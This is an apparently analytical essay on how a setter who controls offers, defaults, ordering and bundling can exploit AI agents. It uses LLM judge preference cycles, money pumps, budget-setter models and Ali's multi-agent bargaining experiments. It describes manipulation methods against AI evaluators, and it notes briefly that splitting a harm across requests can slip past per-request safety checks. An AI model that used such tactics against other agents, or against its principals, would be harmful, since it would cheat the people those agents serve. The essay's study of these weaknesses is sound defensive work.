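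These inconsistencies matter because many benchmarks rank AI systems by how often they beat one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 systems using each of the 20 as the opponent in turn. Only 20% of the systems kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. When they averaged over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the systems. The rankings changed because the sizes of the wins were inconsistent, so someone who chooses the opponent can influence a ranking even without a cycle.

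They address this with a *round-robin tournament*, which compares every system with every other. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often one beats the other. After a correction for the judge's bias towards long answers, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. To save computation, they also designed a tournament that matches each new system with opponents of similar strength. Adding a system to a leaderboard of 20 then takes 5 matches instead of 19.

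A round robin takes away the setter's control over the order of comparisons, but it doesn't remove the cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win and the tie-breaking rule decides. The setter may still be able to choose which options enter. A setter that wants A to win could add a near copy of B, which also loses to A and beats C. If the two versions of B tie with each other and get half a win each, A finishes with 2 wins, each version of B with 1.5, and C with 1.

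Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, two at a time. Each model judged every pair three times on each of four criteria: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of the possible groups of three summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion, but between 33% and 67% of the documents had at least one.

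These figures are less contradictory than they look, because eight summaries make 56 groups of three, so even a rate of 0.8% means about one cycle for every two documents. More surprisingly, some judges' cycles were spread unevenly across documents. When Mistral Small judged coherence, it averaged more than two cycles per document, yet half the documents had none. One document had 17 cycles. Random answers would produce 14 on average, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20.

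The average rate is therefore a poor guide for a setter. A setter who can choose the document or which products to offer can look for the few cases where the judge is least consistent.

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce cycles by cleaning the data used to train judges. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare pairs of answers from 14 AI systems in both orders, and counted a pair as a tie if the order changed the result. Where the comparisons formed a loop, they ranked the answers in it by number of wins and discarded the comparisons that contradicted this ranking. This removed about 20% of the data, and they trained a smaller model on the rest.

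On answers from seven other systems, the share of answers caught in a loop fell from 64.3% for a model trained on all the data to 50.5% for one trained on the cleaned data. Discarding 20% of the data at random had little effect. Yu and colleagues count loops that include ties, such as A beating B while both tie with C, so their percentages are much higher than Xu and colleagues' and can't be compared with them. Although training on the cleaned data made the model more consistent, its agreement with human judgments barely changed, rising from 66.5% to 67.1%.

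### Stable preferences or noise?

A cycle might be a lasting feature of how a model compares options, or it might appear because the model sometimes answers inconsistently. The evidence is mixed. In Yu and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed with each other on only 34.4% of the discarded comparisons, compared with 52.6% of those kept. This suggests that many cycles involve pairs with no clear winner, where chance could decide the answer.

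Gupta and Kumar call the cycles "sparse noise" in one place and "not random noise" in another. They base the first description on the finding that removing cycles from a judge's rankings didn't reliably bring them closer to human rankings. But there were so few cycles that removing them could change little. They base the second on the concentration of cycles in a few documents. This isn't decisive either, because a single random error can create several cycles in one document. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, the error creates six cycles, one with each summary in between.

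Chawla and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for a stable pattern. If each model's answers reflected a single ranking plus random noise, a model that usually chose A over B and B over C would choose A over C at least as often as either of those choices. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the question fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

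A model can break this rule without its preferences forming a cycle. For example, a model that chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time breaks the rule, but still favours A over both B and C. So the test shows that the inconsistency is structured, but not how much of it a setter could use in a pump.

If a cycle is stable, the setter can discover it once, perhaps on a private copy of the model, and use the same sequence of offers against every agent built on that model. If the inconsistency is random noise, a planned sequence is unreliable, but the setter can keep repeating one bad offer. Suppose an agent wrongly accepts a worse option 5% of the time, independently for each offer. After 20 offers, the chance that it has accepted at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. After 50, it is 92%. The setter stops once the agent accepts, so the agent gets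 no chance to correct its mistake.

Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer reduces noise if the model has one underlying ranking. If it draws on several, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, majority voting can make a cycle more reliable. Suppose each answer follows one of three equally likely rankings, drawn at random, the same ones that speed, weight and battery life gave the laptops. The model then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3 each. A setter offering the three swaps of the money pump succeeds with all three about 30% of the time. If the agent instead takes the majority of nine answers, it follows the cycle 86% of the time at each step, and the full pump succeeds about 63% of the time.

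### Trying the pump on language models

Few researchers have gone from finding cycles to exploiting them. Andrews (2026) reports that in 2025 Chadwick and colleagues exploited language models' cyclic preferences with money pumps, and the models' inconsistent probability estimates with Dutch books, which are combinations of bets that guarantee a loss. Such inconsistencies can therefore cost an agent money. How much it would lose in a real sale depends partly on whether it can see its earlier trades, since an agent that remembers owning laptop A may refuse to buy it back.

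It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. Andrews also describes research in which models that wrote more reasoning before answering followed the axioms of rational choice much more closely. Xu and colleagues found that asking a judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but produced more cycles. They prompted older models to judge open-ended answers, so the models or the task may explain the difference.

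*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) recovers several models' preferences from the probabilities they give to each option when they must answer with a single token. The models were coherent about the economic content of their choices, but economically irrelevant features also affected what they chose. With such a model, a setter could do better by changing how an offer looks than by searching for a cycle.

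*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* makes the much stronger claim that any system that predicts the next word must have intransitive preferences, so someone could always pump it. Even if this is right, it doesn't tell us how large the losses would be. Xu and colleagues' stronger judge was least consistent when the options were similar, and an evaluator that sees little difference between two options shouldn't pay much to swap them. But a seller may care a great deal which of two similar laptops the agent buys if one earns the seller ten times the profit. Whoever sets the order of a knockout could therefore benefit from a cycle that would earn almost nothing as a money pump.

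## Take-it-or-leave-it offers and control of the fallback

An evaluator with consistent preferences can't be led through a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together lose it money. However, a setter may still keep all the gains from a deal. This requires only that the setter is the sole source of proposals and that the evaluator ranks the default low.

### One buyer and one seller

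Suppose an AI agent buys cloud storage for a company. After accounting for price, the agent would most like the company to have 50 terabytes, and it likes other amounts less the farther they are from 50 in either direction. The company currently has 20 terabytes. Only one vendor can supply more, and that vendor wants to sell as much as possible.

The default of 20 is 30 away from the agent's ideal, so the agent accepts anything up to 80, which is also 30 away. The vendor offers 80. The agent ends up no better off than before, although a 50-terabyte plan would have suited it perfectly. (If the agent rejects offers that are only as good as the default, the vendor offers slightly less than 80.)

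More generally, call the agent's ideal m and the default q, with q below m. The agent accepts an amount x above m if

x − m ≤ m − q, which means x ≤ 2m − q.

A setter who wants more than the default therefore gets either its own ideal or 2m − q, whichever is smaller.

If the company's contract is about to expire, rejecting the offer would leave it with no storage. With q = 0, the agent accepts anything up to 100. This worse default lets the vendor sell 20 terabytes more. It would make no difference to a vendor whose ideal was 60, because the agent would accept 60 in either case.

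| Default | Vendor's offer | Final amount | Distance from the agent's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | none | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | none | 70 | 20 |

This vendor always leaves the agent exactly as far from its ideal as the default would. In the last row, the agent would like to cut back to 50, but the vendor has no reason to propose that. The agent is therefore safest with a default close to its ideal, and a very generous default can be as bad as a very low one.

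### Budgets and bridges

Romer and Rosenthal developed this model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) to explain public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest budget possible and proposes one to residents, who vote yes or no. If the proposal fails, a default set by law takes effect.

If anyone could make a rival proposal and preferences were single-peaked, the median voter's ideal budget would win, because it would beat any other budget in a majority vote. But when only the official can make proposals, voters must choose between the official's budget and the default. Romer and Rosenthal prove that if the default is below the median ideal, lowering it never reduces the largest budget the official can get approved, and may increase it. Their proof also covers voters who, unlike the storage agent, don't dislike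 overspending and underspending equally.

Voters may therefore be better off if the official can collect some tax without asking them. This raises the default, so the official can no longer threaten them with having no service at all. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal worried about zero-base budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress that would have made government programmes justify their spending from zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but if legislators were unwilling to lose a programme, the agency running it could use the threat of a zero budget to win a larger budget.

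They also give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and must demolish the old one first. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend. Yet if a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the condition of the old one.

In the model, the setter can't change the default. A department that could neglect the old bridge before the vote would gain even more, and the voters would lose. Similarly, if the storage vendor can cancel the company's 20-terabyte plan before offering 100, the agent ends up 50 terabytes from its ideal instead of 30, even though it correctly judged that 100 was no worse than no storage.

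The vendor could get the same result by lying about the default. If the agent wrongly believes that its plan is about to expire, it will accept 100 when it could have kept 20. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) analyses votes in which only the setter knows for certain what happens if the proposal fails. The offer then gives voters evidence about the default, because the setter knew the default when choosing the offer. An agent that only compares the offer with the vendor's description of the default ignores that evidence.

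### Why extra rounds rarely help

Because the storage agent is consistent, a vendor that knows the agent's ideal gains nothing from extra rounds, and raising its offers gradually would leave it worse off. Suppose the vendor offers 60 terabytes first. The agent accepts, and 60 becomes the new default. Because 60 is only 10 away from the ideal, the agent now refuses anything larger. Starting with 90 neither helps nor hurts the vendor, since the agent refuses and the vendor can still offer 80.

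Primo (2002), in *Rethinking Political Bargaining*, found that when a proposer can keep making offers indefinitely, the outcome is the same as in Romer and Rosenthal's single vote, regardless of the number of rounds or the players' impatience. Looking ahead wouldn't help the storage agent, because if it held out for something better, the vendor would offer 80 again.

Extra rounds can help a setter who doesn't know the evaluator's ideal. Suppose the company has no storage, the vendor would most like to sell 100 terabytes, and the agent's ideal is either 40 or 60. The vendor offers 100 first. A myopic agent with an ideal of 60 accepts, because 100 is closer to its ideal than 0 is. If the agent refuses, its ideal must be 40, and the vendor can sell it 80. Either way, the vendor sells as much as it would have if it had known the agent's ideal from the start.

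If the agent looks ahead, this plan fails, because an agent with an ideal of 60 would refuse 100 and wait for 80. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, show that the setter can respond by "leapfrogging". In their model, bargaining ends when the evaluator accepts an offer. The vendor starts with only 20 terabytes and plans to insist on 100 if the agent refuses:

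- An agent with an ideal of 40 accepts 20, because it would never accept 100 and would otherwise get nothing.
- An agent with an ideal of 60 likes 20 and 100 equally, so it is willing to refuse and take 100 in the next round. (With a small cost of delay, the vendor makes the first offer slightly smaller.)

Once the agent has refused 20, the vendor can infer that the agent's ideal is 60 and has no reason to lower its demand. With these numbers, leapfrogging beats selling 80 to either kind of agent if the vendor thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the ideal is 60. But leapfrogging is only one possible equilibrium when both sides are patient. When many different ideals are possible, there can be another equilibrium in which the setter concedes quickly and most evaluators get close to what they want.

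### Evidence from Oregon's schools

Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing their model on school budgets in Oregon. A school district there could spend a certain amount without a vote, and needed voters' approval for anything more. State law based this default amount on the district's 1916 spending and raised it by 6% a year. The default therefore varied widely between districts, and school officials couldn't change it. In many districts it was too low to run the schools, and some schools closed for several months after voters rejected proposed budgets.

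Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. The average first proposal was $957 per student. They estimated that the threat of closure applied when voters believed the default budget was below about $211 per student. Districts just below this threshold proposed budgets 14.3% larger than districts just above it did.

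Voters also seemed to overlook nearly all of the state aid their schools received, which averaged $229 per student. The schools would have received this money even if the budget failed, so the default looked worse than it was. The researchers estimated that aid raised proposed spending by about 30%, with no reduction in local taxes. In many districts, overlooking the aid also put the apparent default below the threshold, which added the further 14.3%. If voters had known about the aid, nearly all the districts would have been above the threshold.

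The results fit the simple model less well above the threshold, where proposals rose with the default instead of falling as the model predicts. Ladha and colleagues point out that the prediction is less clear when officials don't know who will turn out to vote. Still, the study's evidence for the setter's power comes mainly from districts where voters feared that the schools would close.

Officials could also try again if a budget failed. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. An earlier version of the theory assumed that voters were myopic and turnout was random. It predicted that officials would start with a large budget, in case many of their supporters turned out, and reduce it after each defeat.

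Officials usually made little or no change to the budget before a second vote. In the 42 districts that held one, they left the budget unchanged in 16, raised it slightly in 3, and cut it by more than 2% in only 10. Voters may have approved much the same budgets because school closure had become more likely. In a Michigan district that another researcher studied, an identical budget passed on the second vote after more mothers of school-age children turned out.

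A change in Oregon's law later allowed a more direct test. From 1987 to 1990, a district's default was at least as high as its previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this sharply reduced officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This result is harder to explain by lasting differences between districts, because the default changed within the same state.

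District size seems to matter too. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that large districts used low defaults to get more spending than the median voter wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, similarly found that among 544 New York districts, the large ones behaved like budget maximisers while the small ones stayed closer to the median voter's ideal.

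Other evidence suggests that the model exaggerates the setter's power. In experiments by Eavey and Miller (1983), reported in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, a setter with a monopoly on proposals could bargain with a committee but couldn't impose its favourite option. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model places "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The model leaves out much of how people respond to offers they feel are unfair, such as refusing them even when that leaves them worse off. A myopic AI agent that always takes the better of two options may fit the model better than a human committee does.

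### Options that never reach a vote

*Gatekeeping* is the power to keep an option from coming to a vote. In the bridge example, if the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a budget that every voter thinks is too large.

The same can happen when three agents vote on a shared storage plan. Suppose their ideals are 40, 50 and 60 terabytes, and the default is 0. The vendor offers 100, and the agents with ideals of 50 and 60 vote for it. All three agents prefer 60 to 100, but none of them can propose it.

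Each agent judged the offer correctly, so better voting wouldn't solve the problem. The problem is also hard to detect afterwards, because the record shows only that a majority chose 100 over 0, with no mention of 60. To find the missing option, an investigator would have to know what the agents wanted or had asked for.

### When a language model controls the ballot

These requests come from Fuad Ali's bargaining experiments, in which a language model played three representatives. In the GPT-4.1 games described earlier, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and all 15 were harmful to one group. When an offer needed all three votes, only 2 of 24 passed, and both benefited everyone.

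Unanimity therefore protected the groups mostly by leaving them with the default. The setter put the plan that would have benefited all three groups to a final vote in only those 2 cases, and the other two representatives didn't suggest it in any of their 24 counteroffers. But in six further games where the groups' interests were aligned, GPT-4.1 always agreed on the plan that was best for everyone, under both voting rules.

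Ali then tested a smaller set of plans with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. One representative would lose from the proposer's favourite plan, and this representative could publicly request a different one. The proposer then made a single offer, which needed all three votes. These were the payoffs in one game:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
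| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Default | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The representative that made the request voted no, and everyone got the default. To someone who saw only the voting record, this representative would look like the obstacle to a deal, even though it had asked for one that would have helped all three groups.

The proposer also hurt its own group, which ended up with 41 after the proposer asked for 77. A setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model would have offered the other compromise, which gives the proposer's group 57 and is acceptable to everyone.

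Ali tested whether it would help to show the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. In each of 60 games, two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs and the same request, but one also saw this count and a reminder that the offer needed three votes. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 1 in 60 without these additions to 37 in 60 with them, but the reminder might have caused some of the increase.

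A second experiment with 60 new games therefore gave the reminder to both copies of each game and the counts to only one. Agreements that benefited everyone passed in 6 games without the counts and 31 with them, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). In 26 games such an agreement passed only with the counts, and in one game only without them.

The voters had little to do with this difference. They never saw the counts, and they approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone. The requesting representative rejected all 83 offers that would have reduced its group's points. In all 60 games, it had also asked for a plan that benefited everyone, so putting its request to a vote would have given voters such a plan every time.

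Even with the counts, the proposer offered a plan that benefited everyone only about half the time. Choosing at random would have done about as well, since two of the four plans benefited everyone. The proposer offered the compromise that was best for its own group in only 14 of 60 games with the counts, and in 2 without them. It may not have reasoned about votes at all, since it could have succeeded by picking any plan marked with a three.

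These AI setters were therefore much less skilled than the one in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Better instructions may close some of the gap. In another test, Ali replayed earlier GPT-4.1 games and told the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan and how many votes a plan needed to pass. The proposer was also told to assume that representatives would vote for gains and against losses. With these instructions, it was 31.9 percentage points more likely to choose the most profitable plan that could pass, but nobody voted on these offers. Under majority rule, the most profitable plan may harm a minority, so a more skilled setter could be worse for the evaluators.

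The experiments leave out much of what makes real bargaining difficult. The representatives knew all the payoffs, chose from a short list of plans and voted on one final offer. Each study used the same model in all three roles. The voters were also shown directly how their own payoff compared with the default, and Ali had chosen Qwen partly because it rejected every losing offer in a screening test. Their perfect voting record is therefore weak evidence of how AI agents would vote if they had to work out for themselves what an offer or the default was worth. Ali tested how the counts affected actual agreements with only one model and only under unanimity, so the effect may differ in mixed panels, under majority rule or when the setter can make another offer after a rejection.

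## Splitting, bundling and ordering linked decisions

Each plan in Fuad Ali's experiments specified a complete outcome, with a payoff for every group. Many real proposals cover only part of an outcome, such as one purchase from a yearly budget. An evaluator can judge each part correctly and still end up with a combination it would have refused as a whole.

### Spending the budget too early

Suppose an AI agent has a budget of 10 for office equipment and can't keep what it doesn't spend. A supplier sells three packages.

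| Package | Cost | Value to the agent | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 1.17 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 1.50 |

The supplier earns more on A and C, so it offers those first and holds back B. The agent accepts A because A is better than nothing, then accepts C because it can still afford C. By the time the supplier mentions B, the agent has no money left, so it ends up with a total value of 12.

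This is *foreclosure*, in which accepting one proposal rules out a better one that comes later. The agent is still better off than when it started, as we would expect from the proof about consistent evaluators. But it started with enough money to buy B, and it treated that money as worthless when deciding whether to spend it.

The supplier didn't need to sell C, because B was out of reach as soon as the agent bought A. An item that cost 1 and was worth 0.1 would also have put B out of reach. If the supplier had offered B first, the agent would have bought it.

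Airlines face a similar problem when they decide how many cheap seats to sell early. A common solution is a *bid price*, a charge for using up capacity that a later customer might want. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) applies the idea to a budget for calls to language models. With a bid price of 1.4 per unit of budget, the agent buying equipment would accept a package only if its value is more than 1.4 times its cost, so it would refuse A and C and buy B. But the agent needs a good forecast to choose this price. If B never arrives, it ends up with nothing when it could have had 12.

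*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) finds that stating a budget in the prompt isn't enough to make an agent use it to guide decisions, as opposed to just staying under it. In the simulated negotiations of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI buyers whose budgets matched or exceeded the retail price tended to accept a seller's price as soon as it fell below their budget. A seller who reaches such a buyer first can take money that the buyer will need for later purchases.

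*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how models divide a budget between tasks. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, received sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. In one version, the budget capped a model's total writing across all six problems at either 20% or 80% of what it wrote without a limit. The problems came in random order, so the early ones were no more worth solving than the late ones.

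All six models were less accurate on the last problem than on the first, at both budget levels. With the tighter budget, models spent between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, whereas an equal share would have been 16.7%. Wang and colleagues also used each model's results on the same problems, tackled one at a time, to work out the best way to divide each budget. That division would have produced an average of 1.16 more correct answers per set of six.

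These models could see all six problems from the start, so they had an easier task than an agent whose supplier hides B. But the best division relied on hindsight, and the models were rationing their own effort, which may differ from rationing money.

*When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) compares a myopic policy with a forward-looking one, trained to take later needs into account, for an agent that can check the outside world only a limited number of times. Under the tightest budget, the myopic policy used 57% of its budget in the first quarter of the period, compared with 37% for the forward-looking policy. The forward-looking policy scored higher in 25 of 30 trials, but its average accuracy score was only slightly higher, at 0.655 compared with 0.637. Nobody had arranged the order of events to exploit the myopic policy, so a hostile agenda setter might produce a larger gap.

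### Three votes and a result nobody wanted

A panel can have similar trouble when it votes separately on the parts of a plan. Suppose the club is considering a projector, a piano and a coffee machine. It can afford any two, but buying all three would raise the membership fee sharply, which every member considers the worst outcome. The secretary asks for votes on all three items at once, and each member votes for the items in their favourite combination.

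| | Projector | Piano | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | yes | no |
| Omar | yes | no | yes |
| Tess | no | yes | yes |
| Result | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 |

The club buys everything, although nobody voted for that combination and all three members would have preferred any other.

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that the winning combination can be the one with the fewest votes. *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) shows that the winner and every combination close to it may receive no votes. These results concern only the votes, and a combination that nobody voted for might still be an acceptable compromise. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) considers voters' preferences and shows that separate majority votes can miss a Condorcet winner, or choose an outcome that everyone likes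 less than every alternative, as the club did.

The majority cycle over the club's spare room has the same structure. We can ask the members whether they prefer the café to the gym, the gym to the reading room, and the reading room to the café. Ruth answers yes, yes, no; Omar answers no, yes, yes; and Tess answers yes, no, yes. Each question gets a majority of yes answers, although no one with a consistent ranking could answer yes to all three. Brams and colleagues prove that every majority cycle, when put as yes-or-no questions like these, is a case of their paradox.

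They also looked for the paradox in roughly 1.8 million Los Angeles County ballots from November 1990, when Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. None of the ballots matched the winning combination. There are about 268 million ways to vote yes or no on 28 propositions, so this is less surprising than it sounds.

A more revealing example is the county's vote on three related environmental bond propositions. Voters approved two and rejected one, but fewer than 6% of them voted that way on all three, while 26% voted for all three and 25% voted against all three. In 1993, the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American trade agreement NAFTA, though only 18% of members voted for both. But we can't tell from the votes alone how many people disliked the final combination.

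### When separate judgments are safe

An evaluator has *separable* preferences if its preferred answer on each proposal doesn't depend on what happens to the others. The club members' preferences weren't separable, because Omar wanted the coffee machine only if the club didn't buy both of the other items. Anyone who cares about the total bill is likely to have nonseparable preferences. *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) shows that concern about cost has this effect in its model.

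A single evaluator can safely judge proposals one at a time if its preferences are separable and it can accept any combination of proposals. Each correct answer then improves the outcome whatever the other answers are, so the evaluator ends up with its favourite combination regardless of the order of the proposals.

Separability also helps a panel, because separate votes on each item will find the Condorcet winner if there is one. That winner has to beat each combination that differs from it on just one item, and when preferences are separable, each of those contests gives the same result as a separate vote on the item.

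But a panel with separable preferences can vote for something that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose there is no fee rise, and each of the three purchases is worth 1 to each of two members but leaves the third member worse off by 3. Each passes by two votes to one. Every member gains 2 in total from two of the purchases and loses 3 from the other, so all three would have been better off buying nothing. This is another majority cycle, because each purchase wins its own vote but buying nothing would win a unanimous vote against buying all three.

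When preferences are nonseparable, the panel can protect itself by voting on one item at a time and announcing each result before the next vote. In the version with the fee rise, once the projector and the piano have passed, everyone votes against the coffee machine. The last vote is always between two complete outcomes, so a majority must prefer the final result to at least one alternative. Lacy and Niou find that sequential voting therefore prevents the panel from choosing an outcome that loses to every other or that everyone likes least.

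The secretary still has some control, because whichever item comes last will fail. Putting the coffee machine last gives Ruth her favourite pair, and putting the piano last gives Omar his. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) showed that when strategic voters decide issues in sequence, changing the order can't completely prevent these paradoxes.

An AI evaluator gets this protection only if it can see the earlier results and takes them into account. For the same reason, a safety check applied to each request alone can miss a harm that someone has spread over several requests.

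### Two gambles on one page

An evaluator can lose money by judging two decisions separately, even when they share no budget or fee. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices.

| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Choice about a gain | gain $240 | 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing |
| Choice about a loss | lose $750 | 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing |

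Most people prefer the sure gain in the top row and the gamble in the bottom row. Ellis and Freeman (2020) recount in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* that 73% of participants chose that pair. But adding up the outcomes shows that the opposite pair is better.

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and gamble on the loss | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain and sure loss | gain $250 | lose $750 |

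The second combination has the same odds and pays $10 more in both cases. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the two combinations directly, everyone chose the better one.

The two gambles carry the same risk, since the gamble on the loss is the gamble on the gain minus $1,000. The gamble on the gain is worth $250 on average, so people who take the sure $240 give up $10 to avoid the risk. They then take the same risk in the other choice for no extra reward. This habit of judging each choice on its own is called *narrow bracketing*.

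*Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) repeated the experiment in a London laboratory and a survey of the US public, and measured how often people chose the worse combination.

| Setting | Two separate choices | Combinations shown directly |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small real stakes | 28% | 0% |
| Laboratory, small hypothetical stakes | 34% | not tested |
| Laboratory, large hypothetical stakes | 54% | not tested |
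| Survey, large hypothetical stakes | 66% | 6% |

People made these mistakes even though they saw both choices before answering. A myopic evaluator that sees the second choice only after making the first has even less chance to combine them. But narrow bracketing doesn't explain every mistake. With another pair of gambles in the survey, 29% of people still picked the worse combination when they could see the totals, and Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for this.

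They also prove that the trap doesn't depend on people's usual attitudes to gains and losses. If the amount an evaluator would pay to avoid a gamble changes when we add a fixed sum to all the outcomes, someone can design two choices that lead it to a worse combination, costing it up to the difference between the two amounts. Only evaluators with *constant absolute risk aversion* escape, meaning that adding a fixed sum never changes what they would pay to avoid a gamble. One example is an evaluator that maximises expected money, which would never pay anything to avoid a gamble.

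Considering a few decisions together is only a partial solution. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) shows that considering decisions in larger groups makes the mistake easier to avoid. But unless the decision-maker has constant absolute risk aversion, it must consider all the decisions together to rule the mistake out.

### Would language models fall for it?

Published tests of this pair of choices on language models are hard to find, but researchers have tested the attitudes to risk that make the trap work. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, described the same risky choices in terms of either gains or losses. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often with the loss wording. The gap shrank when the models could read more about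 the options first. A model that prefers safe options for gains and risky ones for losses is a good target for the trap.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on questions from classic psychology experiments. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers, including irrational ones. But when a question had several scenarios, the prompt told the models to treat each as completely separate, so the results don't show whether a model would combine its choices without that instruction.

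*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a simulated stock-trading task, in which models nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value, and declined a gamble when its expected value equaled that of the sure option. A model that followed this rule in Tversky and Kahneman's problem would gamble on the gain and accept the sure loss, which is the better combination.

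The same models behaved differently when they rated outcomes instead of choosing between options. Their ratings were almost proportional to the amounts of money when all the outcomes came in one prompt, but grew much more slowly than the amounts when each outcome came in its own prompt. This could matter for a system that scores proposals separately and then compares the scores. Suppose it scores a gain by its square root and a loss by minus its square root. The sure gain scores 15.5 and the gamble on the gain averages 7.9, while the sure loss scores −27.4 and the gamble on the loss averages −23.7. The system would choose the sure gain and the gamble on the loss, as most people did.

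### Riders and packages

A setter can also exploit linked decisions by putting them into a single proposal. Suppose a software vendor offers an AI agent an update worth 10 to its owner, but attaches data-sharing terms that make the owner worse off by 8. The agent compares the package with the default of getting neither, and accepts because the owner gains 2 overall. If it could decide on the two parts separately, it would take the update and refuse the terms, and the owner would gain 10.

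The unpopular part of a package like this is often called a *rider*. The vendor can make the terms worse until they almost cancel out the update's benefit. The agent is then barely better off than under the default, as with the storage vendor's offer.

When a panel decides, the agenda setter doesn't need a popular item. Suppose the club votes on a drum kit for Ruth and a trampoline for Omar.

| | Ruth | Omar | Tess | Votes yes |
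|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drum kit | +3 | −1 | −4 | Ruth |
| Trampoline | −1 | +3 | −4 | Omar |
| Both together | +2 | +2 | −8 | Ruth and Omar |

Each purchase would fail on its own, but the package passes, and Tess loses twice as much as Ruth and Omar gain together. Tullock described this kind of vote trading, but here Ruth and Omar don't have to negotiate because the secretary has written the trade into the proposal.

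By contrast, the purchases that cost one member 3 and gave the others 1 each passed separately but would have failed unanimously as a package. A rule that always splits proposals would therefore leave the club open to these purchases, though it would protect Tess from the drum kit and the trampoline. Always bundling proposals would protect the club from these purchases but expose Tess to the other two. A secretary who can choose whether to split or bundle proposals can exploit either situation.

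A rider can also defeat the proposal it is attached to. In 1846 the US House of Representatives considered giving President Polk $2 million to help negotiate a territorial settlement with Mexico. Opponents of slavery proposed the Wilmot Proviso, which would ban slavery in any land acquired from Mexico, and the House voted to attach it. Brams and colleagues use the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of the members' preferences to work out how the House would have voted between each pair of options. They split two groups with uncertain preferences evenly, so some vote totals include half votes.

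| Contest | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Money alone against no action | money alone | 129½ to 42½ |
| Money with the ban against money alone | money with the ban | 93 to 79 |
| Money with the ban against no action | no action | 107 to 65 |

The money was popular on its own. A majority preferred the money with the ban to the money alone, but a larger majority preferred doing nothing to passing both. Under these preferences, a setter could have blocked the money by proposing the ban as an amendment. A myopic majority would have voted for the amendment, and another majority would then have rejected the amended bill.

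## How order, first offers and wording sway AI choices

A setter who can't add riders or hide options can still choose how to present the options to the evaluator. A consistent evaluator would make the same choice regardless of presentation. This was the fourth assumption in the proof that swaps can't hurt the evaluator, but AI systems often violate it, and a setter can exploit that in several ways.

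| What the setter controls | Example in a laptop marketplace |
|---|---|
| Place in a list | which laptop appears at the top of the page |
| Order of arrival | which seller's offer reaches the agent first |
| First number | the price a seller asks before any haggling |
| Preselection | which laptop is already in the basket |
| Labels and wording | a "best seller" tag |

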